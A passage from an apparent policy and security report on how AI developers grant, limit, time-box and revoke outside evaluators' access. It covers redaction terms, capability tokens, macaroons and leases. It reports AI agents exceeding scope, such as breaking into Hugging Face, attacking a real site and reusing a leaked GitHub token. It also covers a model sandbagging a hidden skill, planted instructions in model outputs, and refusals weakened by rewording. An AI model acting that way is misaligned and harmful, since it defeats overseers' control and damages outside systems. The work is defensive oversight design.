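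In Myers and Liskov's scheme, each owner can relax only its own restrictions. The sandbagging report draws on the developer's activations and the evaluator's questions, so both owners have to agree before anyone publishes it. By default, a developer can veto any finding that draws on its secrets, and publication terms are mostly promises about how it will use that veto.

"Where" means that information leaves through a known point. In METR's assessment of four companies in early 2026, that point was each company's review of the non-public material METR wanted to use. A researcher who described the same material in a conference talk would have bypassed that review. "When" can be a date or an event, such as the day the developer fixes a flaw in its safeguards. Dates suit commercial secrets because a training method that would help a rival today may be common knowledge in a year.

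A rule can answer one of these questions carefully and still fail on another. Suppose the terms allow the evaluator to publish the average probe score over a set of prompts. In the toy model, the score of an activation $(a_1, a_2)$ was $-a_2$, so an evaluator who chooses only one prompt can publish an "average" that reveals $a_2$ for that prompt. This rule lacks the property that Zdancewic and Myers (2001) defined in *Robust Declassification*. A system is robust if an attacker who can interfere with it learns no more than one who only watches. The developer could get close to robustness by requiring several hundred prompts and having the evaluator commit to them before seeing any scores.

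Zdancewic and Myers considered an attacker who wants more information released, but a developer often wants less released, or only certain parts. It makes sense to extend their idea so that no interested party can influence what is released, whether by adding to it or by holding something back. This extension goes beyond their definition.

A developer can steer readers without making a false statement. In the public version of an August 2026 report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below two. In that version, Anthropic said the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above two was plausible. METR, which had read the private version, calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly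 two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but few readers would have guessed how close that estimate was to two.

METR could catch this because it had both versions. It had done similar work in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model (METR, 2026). Anthropic supplied the unredacted text, and METR reviewed both the argument and the redactions (the passages removed for publication).

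### What METR and Apollo may publish

Some of METR's earlier agreements required it to submit evaluation reports to the company for approval. The early 2026 pilot dropped this requirement for the public report, and METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication only to notify them. Each company could still redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself, and METR disclosed a redaction only when it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions. Several details that supported METR's main claims were removed without a note. METR also says it set a relatively high threshold for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

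The next large assessment had better terms on this point. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data and staff interviews to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, had the same terms.

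METR used these rights to publish an unusually blunt account. It could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in reaching them. A table in the assessment lists which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR says it described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, though some were hard to describe clearly without revealing the redacted information.

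The main public conclusion was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public argument is based on an index of model capabilities and similar estimates, while METR relied most on material that readers can't see. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which is relevant to whether the acceleration will continue.

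Some internal data did become public. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument fails once the unreleased models are added to the chart. Whoever chooses the data points on such a chart therefore has considerable control over what readers conclude.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's summary of its November 2026 terms with OpenAI. Apollo will publish two reports on whether OpenAI's models might covertly work against the company. The reports will give Apollo's methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, which can include the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how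 the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them.

The ban on redacting unfavourable findings comes closer than any other term in either agreement to robustness against the developer. It is hard to enforce because an unfavourable finding about a company's internal systems will usually also contain confidential information, which OpenAI can cite as its reason for redacting. The word "simply" also lets OpenAI redact a finding partly because it is unfavourable, as long as it has another reason.

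Apollo also agreed not to publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a week during training, for example, Apollo would need either OpenAI's formal confirmation or its own evidence, such as the logs, before publishing that. A fair reason for this restriction is that an engineer may misremember, and a company will probably take more care over a formal statement than over a chat. But OpenAI already knows the finding when it decides whether to attest. Apollo's protection is that it may report a refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

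Some outside assessors report mainly to the developer rather than the public. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, signed an agreement with OpenAI in the same round. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish what it learns as the work goes on.

### The dispute over redaction

Developers give two reasons for withholding evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. The company's approach is to let evaluators see a great deal and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with everyone else. For the November redactions, Anthropic cited "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a safety concern as well as a commercial one,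 because if rapid progress is dangerous, publishing information that speeds it up would add to the danger.

Readers of a redacted assessment have to trust the evaluator. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee responsible for business and science, asked Anthropic for the full assessment in late November. Pip White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking instead for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that commercial sensitivity may justify not publishing the material, but doesn't prevent Anthropic from disclosing it in confidence to a committee whose job is scrutiny. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of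 getting the assessment at all, and urged the US Congress to subpoena the full version.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) made the general case against private evidence before either agreement's results were out. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote it in a personal capacity. Cotra argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young for anyone to "verify" a company's safety claims, most of which are too vague to be false, and that investigators should produce evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Companies could then copy each other's safety practices, which they rarely discuss in private because doing so is socially and legally awkward. Outside scientists, who gain less from speed, could join the argument about standards. Everyone could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

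Cotra argues that readers will generally have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but should not also have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions. The November assessment falls well short of that standard. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff who worked on the headline estimate agreed with it, so apparently some did not. Readers have little evidence for judging whether that minority was right.

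Cotra doesn't expect complete openness. METR's report on its August 2026 investigation of a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, described the methods but left out the prompts and code. Cotra thinks a careful reader of that report can still interpret the events about as well as its authors. The November investigation was different because it examined how fast a company's research was moving, and the numbers needed as evidence were largely the company's trade secrets. The sandbagging test is closer to the Hugging Face investigation, since scores before and after fine-tuning reveal little about how to build the model. A developer would therefore have a weak case for redacting them.

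### A rule against selective release

Even if every developer obeyed a ban on redacting for bad motives, the published findings could still mislead readers. Suppose an evaluation produces ten alarming findings and ten reassuring ones, and eight of the alarming findings contain trade secrets but only two of the reassuring ones do. A developer that redacts every trade secret and nothing else leaves two alarming findings and eight reassuring ones. Evidence of rapid progress could easily follow this pattern, because the same figures that worry the public would interest a competitor. A good rule therefore has to ensure that readers learn something about what is missing, as well as limit the developer's discretion.

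The following rule tries to do both. It is a new construction that borrows from the agreements above, and nobody has tested it.

1. Before the test starts, the two sides write a blank report. It lists each question, the form of its answer and the evidence that will support it. Each side marks the fields it will withhold and gives a reason from an agreed list, such as "training method" or "secret test question". Neither side can add a mark to these fields once results exist.
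2. The evaluator publishes its answer to every question, with its confidence, whatever the answer is.
3. If an unforeseen finding turns up, either side may ask a referee cleared to read everything to withhold part of it. The referee agrees only if the same request would have succeeded had the result gone the other way, and removes as little as possible.
4. For every redaction, the evaluator states the reason, which conclusion relied on the missing evidence, which way that evidence pointed, and whether the conclusion would stand without it. If such a note would itself reveal the secret, the referee approves a vaguer one.
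5. Each redaction ends on a set date unless the referee renews it. If either side stops the evaluation early, the evaluator may say so.

The first clause is the main protection against steering. Because the parties choose which fields to withhold before anyone knows the results, the same fields are published whatever the results are, and readers can't infer from a blank field whether its contents were embarrassing. In the sandbagging test, the developer might withhold the layer the probe used, and the evaluator would withhold its questions, but the report would still include the hacking scores from before and after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning exposed a hidden skill, as it did with Oak, the developer could not then withhold those scores by claiming they were commercially sensitive.

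A developer could still mark half the blank report as secret. The evaluator would see this before starting work, and could decline the job or publish the list of marked parts. OpenAI already publicly describes some of the confidentiality and publication terms it sets for outside testers, so a developer could publish the blank report in the same way.

A harder problem is that developers often have a good idea of the results beforehand. Anthropic had its own estimates of the speed-up months before METR's assessment and could have predicted which fields would look alarming. The referee should therefore apply the opposite-result test to the first set of marks too.

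Under this rule Anthropic could probably still have withheld most of what it withheld in November, since a referee would accept that figures on training and computing help competitors whichever conclusion they support. Readers would know more about what was missing but still could not see it. To check METR's judgement, someone else has to read the same evidence. A second evaluator could do so under the same confidentiality terms and publish only whether it reached the same conclusions and how confident it was. Byrne's committee could do something similar, though it would need technical advisers to whom Anthropic was willing to give access. Either arrangement would let a few more people read the evidence, which is a much smaller release than publication.

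## Capability tokens for delegating limited access

Capability tokens let someone pass on part of their own access without going back to the developer. In the sandbagging test, the developer grants rights to the evaluator's lead, but other people will do much of the work. The analyst needs some of those rights for a few weeks, and an AI agent working for the analyst may need a small part of them for ten minutes. If the developer had to edit its access matrix for every handover, people would be tempted to ask once for broad rights and share them.

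### Lists and tokens

A system can store the access matrix by column or by row. If it stores columns, each object has an **access control list** of who may use it. If it stores rows, each user or program holds **capability tokens**, which are unforgeable references that each name an object and permit certain operations on it.

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT described such tokens in 1966, for computers that ran many people's programs at once. Every computation had a list of tokens. Each token pointed to an object, such as a block of memory, and specified whether the computation could read, write or execute it. A program could start a second program and give it some of its own tokens with fewer rights, but could not pass on a right it lacked. One purpose was to prevent a faulty program from destroying its user's files during debugging.

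In the later object-capability model, a program consists of objects that send each other messages, and an object can send messages only to objects it holds a reference to. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) set out such a framework for letting separately written programs cooperate with less risk of damaging each other.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that lists and tokens aren't equivalent, even though they can record the same matrix, because a matrix doesn't specify how its cells may change. A list has to name its users, so administrators usually list accounts, and every program the analyst runs then gets all of the analyst's rights. Tokens don't have to name anyone, so two programs run by the same person can hold different rights. Permission to change one entry in a list usually comes with permission to change the whole list, so a developer that let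 the lead add an analyst to a checkpoint's list would probably be letting the lead add anyone. With tokens, the lead can pass on only rights the lead already has.

### Narrowing a token

**Attenuation** means deriving a weaker token from a stronger one. Suppose the developer gives the lead a token $t_0$ for reading activations anywhere in one checkpoint. The lead derives $t_1$, which covers only layers 20 to 40, and gives it to the analyst. The analyst derives $t_2$ from $t_1$ and gives it to an AI agent. This token lets the agent apply only one particular probe at layer 20 and see only its score.

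A request specifies an operation, a layer, a prompt and the form of the result. Let $P(t)$ be the set of requests that token $t$ permits. If someone derives $t'$ from $t$ by adding a condition $c$, then

$$P(t') = P(t) \cap \{q : c(q) \text{ is true}\} \subseteq P(t).$$

A new condition can remove requests from the set but can't add any. Applying this twice gives $P(t_2) \subseteq P(t_1) \subseteq P(t_0)$, and a longer chain works the same way.

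This assumes the developer's server already offers probe scores to anyone who may read the activations. If it doesn't, the analyst can write a small program that holds $t_1$, reads the activation, computes the score and returns only the score. The agent gets a token for the program and never sees $t_1$. The agent can't learn anything the analyst couldn't have computed, because the program gets all its information about the model through $t_1$.

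The analyst has to fix the probe as well as the layer. In the toy model, the deception probe returns $-a_2$. An agent that could also submit the probe (1, 0) would get $a_1$ and so have the entire activation. Its token would still not exceed $t_1$, but restricting the agent to scores would achieve nothing.

Tokens with different parents can combine, just as rights can. If the developer gives the analyst a token for editing the toy model's last activation and gives the tester a token for reading its logits, the two can pool their results and recover weights that neither token covers. The developer therefore has to compute the closure of everything the evaluator's staff collectively hold. Tokens derived from a single parent can't create this problem, because the parent's closure already includes everything they allow in combination.

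### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduces a token for web services that any holder can restrict further without contacting the service. These restrictions are called **caveats**.

The design relies on a keyed hash, $\mathrm{HMAC}(k, m)$, which turns a key $k$ and a message $m$ into a short string. Nobody can feasibly work out the key from the string, or produce the string without the key. The developer's server keeps a secret root key $K$. To issue a macaroon with identifier $n$, it computes a first signature, then uses each signature as the key for signing the next caveat:

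$$s_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(K, n), \qquad s_i = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_{i-1}, c_i).$$

The macaroon contains the identifier, the caveats and only the last signature. A holder adds a caveat by signing it with the current signature as the key and replacing that signature with the result. The next holder can't remove the caveat, because that would require the earlier signature. When a request arrives, the server recomputes the chain from $K$, checks that the result matches the macaroon's signature and checks that every caveat is true of the request.

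A macaroon for the sandbagging test might grow like this (the example is invented):

| Who adds the caveats | Caveats | What the macaroon then permits |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, for the lead | checkpoint = candidate-3; operation = read activations or get score; time before 30 June; user is cleared | Reading or scoring any layer until 30 June |
| Lead, for the analyst | layer = 20 to 40; prompt in sandbagging set; time before 12 June | Reading or scoring those layers on test prompts until 12 June |
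| Analyst, for an AI agent | operation = get score; probe = 7; layer = 20; time before 14:10 on 3 June | Getting one probe's score on test prompts for ten minutes |

The agent's macaroon contains all three time limits and expires at the earliest of them. If the analyst mistakenly wrote "31 July" in the last row, the agent would still lose access on 12 June.

The caveat "user is cleared" requires confirmation from another service. Birgisson and colleagues call this a third-party caveat and consider it their main innovation. Before making a request, the holder logs in to the evaluator's own identity service, which returns a second macaroon as proof of clearance. This second macaroon can expire within minutes, and the holder's software ties it to the original so that nobody can reuse it with a different one.

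The developer's server then needs no accounts for the evaluator's staff and no record of who is making each request. An evaluator may like that privacy, but it is a problem for a developer that wants to exclude people who also work on a rival's model. Such a developer can add a caveat that requires confirmation from a clearance service it runs itself. The lead cannot waive that requirement, because no holder can remove a caveat.

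Macaroons of this kind have a weakness when the two sides distrust each other. Verifying a macaroon requires $K$, and anyone with $K$ can forge new ones, so only the issuing server can verify them. The evaluator can read the caveats but can't tell whether the signature is valid without presenting the macaroon to the server. Birgisson and colleagues outline a public-key version that others could verify.

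### The confused deputy

A server can check every user's rights correctly and still misuse its own. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates code for the machine, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it because it had permission to write there.

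Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and the operators, with no way to specify which to use. He does not blame the user's request or the code that wrote the output. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. The rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

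An evaluation service on the developer's servers could fail in the same way. Because it runs jobs for several evaluators, it might hold rights to read every checkpoint and write to a shared results store. The analyst sends it a job that names a checkpoint, a probe and an output file. If the service uses its own rights to open whatever the job names, the analyst could, through a typing error or on purpose, get scores from a checkpoint outside the grant or overwrite another evaluator's results.

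Hardy's remedy is for the user to supply tokens instead of names. The analyst's job would include one token for the checkpoint and another for the output file, and the service would run the job using only those two. It would write the usage log with a token of its own. An analyst without a token for an unreleased checkpoint would have no way to request it.

This doesn't prevent every such attack. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016) that tokens don't stop an attacker who can influence which of its own tokens the deputy uses. For example, if an analyst's job asks for "the newest checkpoint" and the service looks it up among its own tokens, the analyst has chosen an object without presenting a token for it. Using tokens alone, Rajani and colleagues could rule out all such attacks only by restricting programs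 so heavily that the programs became almost useless. Tracking where each value in a program came from prevented the attacks with fewer restrictions. The evaluation service could apply a simple version of this tracking by rejecting any job whose contents would select one of the service's own tokens.

### AI agents as delegates

An evaluator's AI agents need narrower rights than its staff. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on one issue in a software project. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and should have no other access to the user's session. Nobody can know these rights before the user states the task, and working them out from an ordinary sentence is still a research problem. An evaluation plan is usually more exact. If it lists the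 checkpoint, layer, probe and prompts, a simple program can derive the agent's token from it.

Instructions to the agent cannot replace the token, because something outside the model has to enforce the limits. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a model enforces a rule correctly 99 per cent of the time, an attacker can look for the 1 per cent of cases where it fails.

Agents can also become confused deputies. The tested model's answers are untrusted text. If an answer contains an instruction such as "also save the activations to the public folder", an agent reading it might follow the instruction, using rights the analyst gave it for another purpose.

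Dividing the work among several agents only partly solves this. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that influence can flow back up a chain of delegation, because the agent that assigned the task reads the result. Suppose one agent reads transcripts and reports to a coordinating agent that can read layers 20 to 40. An instruction planted in a transcript could reach the coordinator through the report. Parisel therefore includes in an agent's effective autonomy the actions of every agent it can influence. This is a cautious way to find risky arrangements and doesn't show that an attack would succeed. The evaluator could reduce the risk here by having the transcript agent return only a number for each transcript.

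The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed how far agents can exceed their assigned task. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI revealed that its own agents had caused it during an internal evaluation (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (2026) says that nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face and that they got past controls meant to isolate them. Capability tokens alone would not have been enough to contain the agents either, because a token limits an agent only where a server checks it and the agent can't bypass that server.

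On 4 August, *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) described two incidents in outside evaluators' tests, both separate from the Hugging Face case. The UK AI Security Institute had given agents internet access so that they could download tools for attacking a simulated network. It found 19 events in which agents went beyond the test's scope, two of them involving an OpenAI model. The instructions had identified the networks to attack but had not explained what the agents could and couldn't do on the open internet, which the institute considers a possible cause.

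The other incident happened at the testing company Irregular. The models believed they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. The invented target had the same name as a real website, and a model attacked the real one. If the model had been able to reach machines only through tokens for the simulated ones, the shared name would have been harmless.

OpenAI announced a review of its approach to third-party testing. The review was to cover how to identify high-risk evaluations, agree on their scope and decide on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It would also cover isolation, credential handling, monitoring, conditions for stopping a test and incident reporting. These were topics for review, not yet rules. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the company published four areas and seven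 principles for outside safety assessors, including time to fix findings before publication.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, because the July incident showed that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models. An evaluator could link such monitoring to its agents' tokens with a third-party caveat, so that each request needs a fresh confirmation from the monitor. If the monitor raised an alarm, it would stop issuing confirmations and the agents would lose access within minutes, whereas a token without such a caveat is harder to cancel.

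### Copying and auditing tokens

A developer's security team might still prefer lists, because it can check a single list to find out who can read the activations at layer 20. With macaroons, any holder can derive a new one without telling the server. The server can log every request and its caveats, but the log shows only who has used the access, not who else could have. The clearance caveat largely solves this problem, because if every use requires a fresh login by someone on the developer's clearance list, that list contains everyone who could use any macaroon derived from the original.

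The same caveat limits the harm from a copied token. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, OpenAI's model reused a token for the code-sharing site GitHub that another lab's agent had left where anyone could read it. The token would probably have been useless to the model if it had also required its owner's login. A dishonest analyst could still run requests for a friend, but could do so just as easily under an access control list.

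It is easier to stop programs from passing tokens on. Miller and colleagues explain that in an object-capability system, a program can send a token only to programs it can already reach, so an analyst's agent with no connection to the tester's agent can't send it one. If agents need to communicate, a gateway can check each token they send against a written policy. Rajani and colleagues cite the Firefox browser, which checks references that pass between websites in a similar way.

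Tokens also have practical drawbacks. Madden (2024), in a talk on macaroons, lists the lack of a formal standard as a reason not to use them. Hardy warned that when systems added tokens to older mechanisms, the combined disadvantages sometimes outweighed the advantages. A developer can reduce that risk by using a list to set which people are cleared and tokens to set what each person or agent may do. The evaluation service should then never use its own broad rights for a job that arrives without a token.

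## Time limits and revocation

The analyst's macaroon expired on 12 June because the lead had written that date into it. An expiry date doesn't determine what happens to a fine-tuning run still in progress at midnight. It also doesn't let the developer end access early if, for example, the analyst loses a laptop on 3 June and the developer wants to cut off access that afternoon.

### Roles with a timetable

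In *TRBAC* (2001), Bertino, Bonatti and Ferrari gave each role a timetable. A user gets a role's permissions by activating the role, and can do so only while the system has it switched on. If $R_t$ is the set of roles that are on at time $t$, then

$$R_{t+1} = (R_t \cup \mathrm{On}_t) \setminus \mathrm{Off}_t,$$

where $\mathrm{On}_t$ and $\mathrm{Off}_t$ are the roles that instructions switch on and off at that moment. An instruction can follow a calendar, such as "weekdays from nine to five, between 1 and 12 June". It can also follow another role. In the paper's hospital example, the night nurses' role comes on whenever the night doctors' role does. A developer could similarly allow fine-tuning only while one of its security engineers is on duty.

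When two instructions conflict, the one with higher priority applies, and if their priorities are equal, the role is switched off. A security officer can override the timetable at any time, and can switch a role off for one person, such as someone who has lost a laptop, while colleagues keep it. Some sets of rules make no sense, such as "when this role comes on, switch it off", and Bertino and colleagues provide a quick check that rejects them.

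The system checks the timetable when someone activates a role, but this doesn't settle what happens to a run that starts on time and continues past the permitted period. Joshi, Bertino and colleagues later extended the model in *A Generalized Temporal Role-Based Access Control Model* because the original restricted only the times at which roles are enabled.

### Checks during use

Park and Sandhu (2004), in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, dealt with access that lasts. In their model, the system can check a request beforehand and then keep checking while the user exercises the right. For user $s$, object $o$ and right $r$, the two rules are

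$$\text{allowed}(s,o,r) \Rightarrow \text{pre}(s,o,r), \qquad \text{stopped}(s,o,r) \Leftarrow \neg\,\text{on}(s,o,r).$$

The first rule requires the user to pass the initial check, though other rules may still block access. The second requires the system to end access as soon as the continuing check fails. These checks can cover facts about the user and the object, actions the user must perform, and the state of the system, such as whether it is under attack.

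Using a right can also change the facts the next check relies on. In one of Park and Sandhu's examples, ten people may use an object at once, and when an eleventh arrives, the system cuts off whoever started first. A similar counter could enforce the cumulative training limit that fine-tuning needs. The developer's server would stop the run at step 160, at midnight on 12 June or when a security alarm sounds, whichever comes first. The grant should specify whether the server then keeps or deletes the half-trained checkpoint.

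### Duties after use

Deleting that checkpoint is a duty that follows use, and Park and Sandhu left such duties out of their core model. In *Distributed Usage Control*, Pretschner, Hilty and Basin (2006) examined whether the data supplier can enforce such a duty, can only observe whether the recipient has met it, or has to rely on trust.

The developer can delete a checkpoint on its own server without anyone's help. It can't see whether the evaluator has destroyed every copy of exported activations, but it can ask for logs showing that someone ran the deletion commands, and the contract can set a penalty if they didn't. The developer also has to trust the analyst not to repeat what the activations showed. Pretschner and colleagues conclude that this kind of trust must exist before the data changes hands. The evaluator must likewise trust the developer if the developer has seen its secret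 questions.

*Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (Akaichi, Flouris and colleagues, 2025) gives each duty a start time and a deadline, so that software can check the logs to see whether someone has fulfilled or violated it. "Delete the exported activations within 30 days of 12 June" would fit this form. Akaichi and colleagues also note that Park and Sandhu's model still has no standard specification or widely adopted implementation, so a developer would have to build much of this itself.

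### Leases and switches

A **lease** is a right that ends unless the holder renews it. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced the idea for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. A computer with a ten-second lease on a file could use its copy for ten seconds without checking whether the file had changed. If the computer crashed, the server only had to wait for the lease to run out before changing the file. In the system studied, ten-second leases cut the traffic from these checks for unshared files to about a tenth of its level without leases. Longer leases reduced traffic little further and meant longer waits after a crash.

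The length of a lease on an evaluator's access involves a similar trade-off. Suppose the analyst's software holds a one-hour lease on probe scores and renews it while the analyst is logged in. If the analyst leaves the project, access ends within the hour, even if nobody cancels it. A one-minute lease would end access sooner, but a brief network fault could then interrupt an overnight hacking test.

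The developer needs a way to end access before the lease runs out. C2 Wiki's *Caretaker Pattern* describes a small program, the **caretaker**, that sits between the user and the object and passes on each request until someone cuts its connection to the object. The wiki traces the idea to Redell's 1974 thesis, *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, which examined the conflict between handing out access freely and taking it back later.

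The developer gives the lead a token for a caretaker and keeps the switch that cuts off access. The lead can put a second caretaker in front of the first and give the analyst a token for that one. The lead can then cut off only the analyst, while the developer can cut off the lead and everyone who got access through the lead. Miller and colleagues therefore call it a myth that capability tokens are irrevocable. Miller and Shapiro argue in *Paradigm Regained* that earlier proofs that tokens couldn't support revocation were based only on who held which permission and left out what programs such as the caretaker do.

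The switch works only if every path to the object goes through the caretaker. If a fine-tuning request returns a direct token for the new checkpoint, that token will still work after revocation, so the caretaker has to wrap the new checkpoint as well. The switch also can't recall copies that someone has already sent to colleagues.

### Keys and data left behind

The ability to revoke access is useful only if someone knows when to use it. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had used one of its API keys (secret strings that identify a paying customer's software) for three weeks in March. A METR researcher had put the key on a personal rented server, along with some AI agents and a web application written largely by AI. The application was supposed to require a Google login, but a bug disabled that requirement without any warning. An attacker found the site and got the key by asking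 an agent for it.

The attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free. METR didn't notice at first because its evaluations normally use huge amounts of computing and produce many strange errors. No budget ran out because the credits were free, and at the time METR had no way to set a spending limit on such a key.

This incident is evidence of how long misuse of a live key can go unnoticed. It was not what Hurel and colleagues call access persistence, where access outlasts its purpose, because the key was in current use and opened only public models. A short lease might not have helped much, because the attacker had also installed a backdoor on the server and could have used it to collect each new key. A cap on total use would have limited the loss. METR's *How we protect confidential information* describes an internal proxy that checks authorisation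 on every request, as a caretaker could, but the stolen key worked without going through the proxy.

The second incident concerned stored data. In May, attackers who may have wanted access to advanced models probed METR's public systems, tried stolen passwords and sent deceptive messages to staff. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a database of unpublished evaluation results. The database was meant to hold only results from non-sensitive models, but it also contained some sensitive model outputs. An outside security researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had probed that part of the site in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw.

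Developers can't fix this kind of exposure by cancelling a key, because the outputs are already on the evaluator's machines. METR has since shortened the life of its credentials, added alerts for unusual key use and separated its public applications from its internal systems.

### Rights that nobody can take back

The table sorts what an evaluator may receive by whether the developer can withdraw it. The classification is new and based on the mechanisms above.

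| What the evaluator has | Can the developer withdraw it? | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to send queries | Yes, at once | The answers already received |
| Passwords, keys and tokens | Yes, if the developer knows about them | Whatever someone did with them |
| A checkpoint on the developer's server | Yes, by deleting it | Outputs, training data and settings |
| Exported activations | No, it can only require deletion | Possibly every copy |
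| Copied weights | No | The whole model |
| What people have learned | No | Their memory of it |

A simple calculation shows why the last three need stricter conditions. Let $q$ be the chance that a grant turns out to be a mistake and $h$ the harm that misuse does each day. The developer can stop misuse of a revocable right after $D$ days, counting the time it takes to notice. Misuse of an irreversible one goes on for the $T$ days that the material stays valuable. If the evaluation is worth $B$ to the developer, measured in the same units as the harm, the grant is worth making when

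$$q < \frac{B}{hD} \;\text{ if it is revocable}, \qquad q < \frac{B}{hT} \;\text{ if it is not.}$$

Suppose the developer takes three weeks to notice a mistake, as in METR's case, and the material stays valuable for a year. The chance of a mistake that the developer can accept is then about 17 times smaller for an irreversible right than for a revocable one. It needs that extra confidence before granting the right, because it can't undo the grant later. It could require a second approval, inspect the evaluator's security, and ask for an argument that no revocable grant would be enough. In the sandbagging test, the evaluator can run both probes and fine-tuning on the developer's server, so copying the weights would be hard to justify.

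The calculation assumes that harm builds up steadily. If someone can do all the damage in an hour, a revocation process that takes three weeks prevents none of it. The right to read weights with unrestricted output carries this risk, and the right to query a helpful-only model may too, because the developer cannot take back a dangerous answer. The developer should judge such rights as if granting them were irreversible.

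### Short testing windows

A developer can reduce these risks by giving evaluators less time, but that may weaken the evaluation. SecureBio still completed a good deal of testing in the week it had access to two pre-release checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from 2 to 9 April 2026. It ran a 322-question virology test at least ten times, and the newer checkpoint outscored every human expert who had taken the test. SecureBio also ran three other question sets and two sets of agent tasks, and three specialists spent about 22 hours talking with the models.

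The specialists found that they could sometimes weaken refusals by rewording a request. SecureBio didn't systematically test the safeguards against such attempts and was unsure whether they would stop a highly motivated user. It doesn't attribute this to the short window. The protein-design tasks also produced few usable results because the model refused so many of them. For those tasks, a helpful-only version would probably have been more useful than extra days.

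In 2025, METR complained about the limited time it had to test OpenAI's o3. The clearest example of a time limit affecting an evaluation is the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game, where the blue team missed Oak because it ran out of time for fine-tuning. However, that limit was on working hours, and only one team took part.

Time limits are most likely to damage evaluations that look for something unexpected, such as hidden behaviour. In these evaluations, the evaluator works in rounds, using each result to decide what to try next. If a round of fine-tuning and testing takes a day, a week allows seven rounds, however many people or machines the evaluator has. Fixed tests are affected least, because an evaluator can run thousands of questions in parallel.

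### Expiry tied to completed work

Rights can also end when the work is done. Park and Sandhu cite earlier research by Thomas and Sandhu that treated a right as permission to do something once, or a set number of times, as part of a particular task. For the sandbagging test, the rights might end like this (the figures are invented):

| Right | Ends when the evaluator has | Ends at the latest on |
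|---|---|---|
| Get probe scores | scored 400 test prompts and 400 ordinary ones | 12 June |
| Fine-tune | trained the candidate and a comparison model on the agreed challenges | 20 June |
| Sample the fine-tuned checkpoints | finished the hacking tests and repeated any disputed result | 30 June |

The latest end dates move one day later for each day the developer's server is down, so an outage doesn't use up the evaluator's time. The keys remain on short leases. If the analyst finishes the probe scores on 5 June, the right granted for that work ends a week early, as least privilege requires.

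This arrangement gives the developer somewhat less certainty. It has to plan its release around the latest date, and credentials may stay active longer than under a single short window. The latest dates are necessary because an evaluator that wants to keep its access could leave the last run unfinished. The evaluator also has to describe its work in advance, which may reveal something about its tests. The server can count prompts and training steps, but those counts don't show whether the evaluator has seen enough to reach a conclusion. After a surprising result, the two sides will have to agree on further work, ideally through a procedure settled before the test began.

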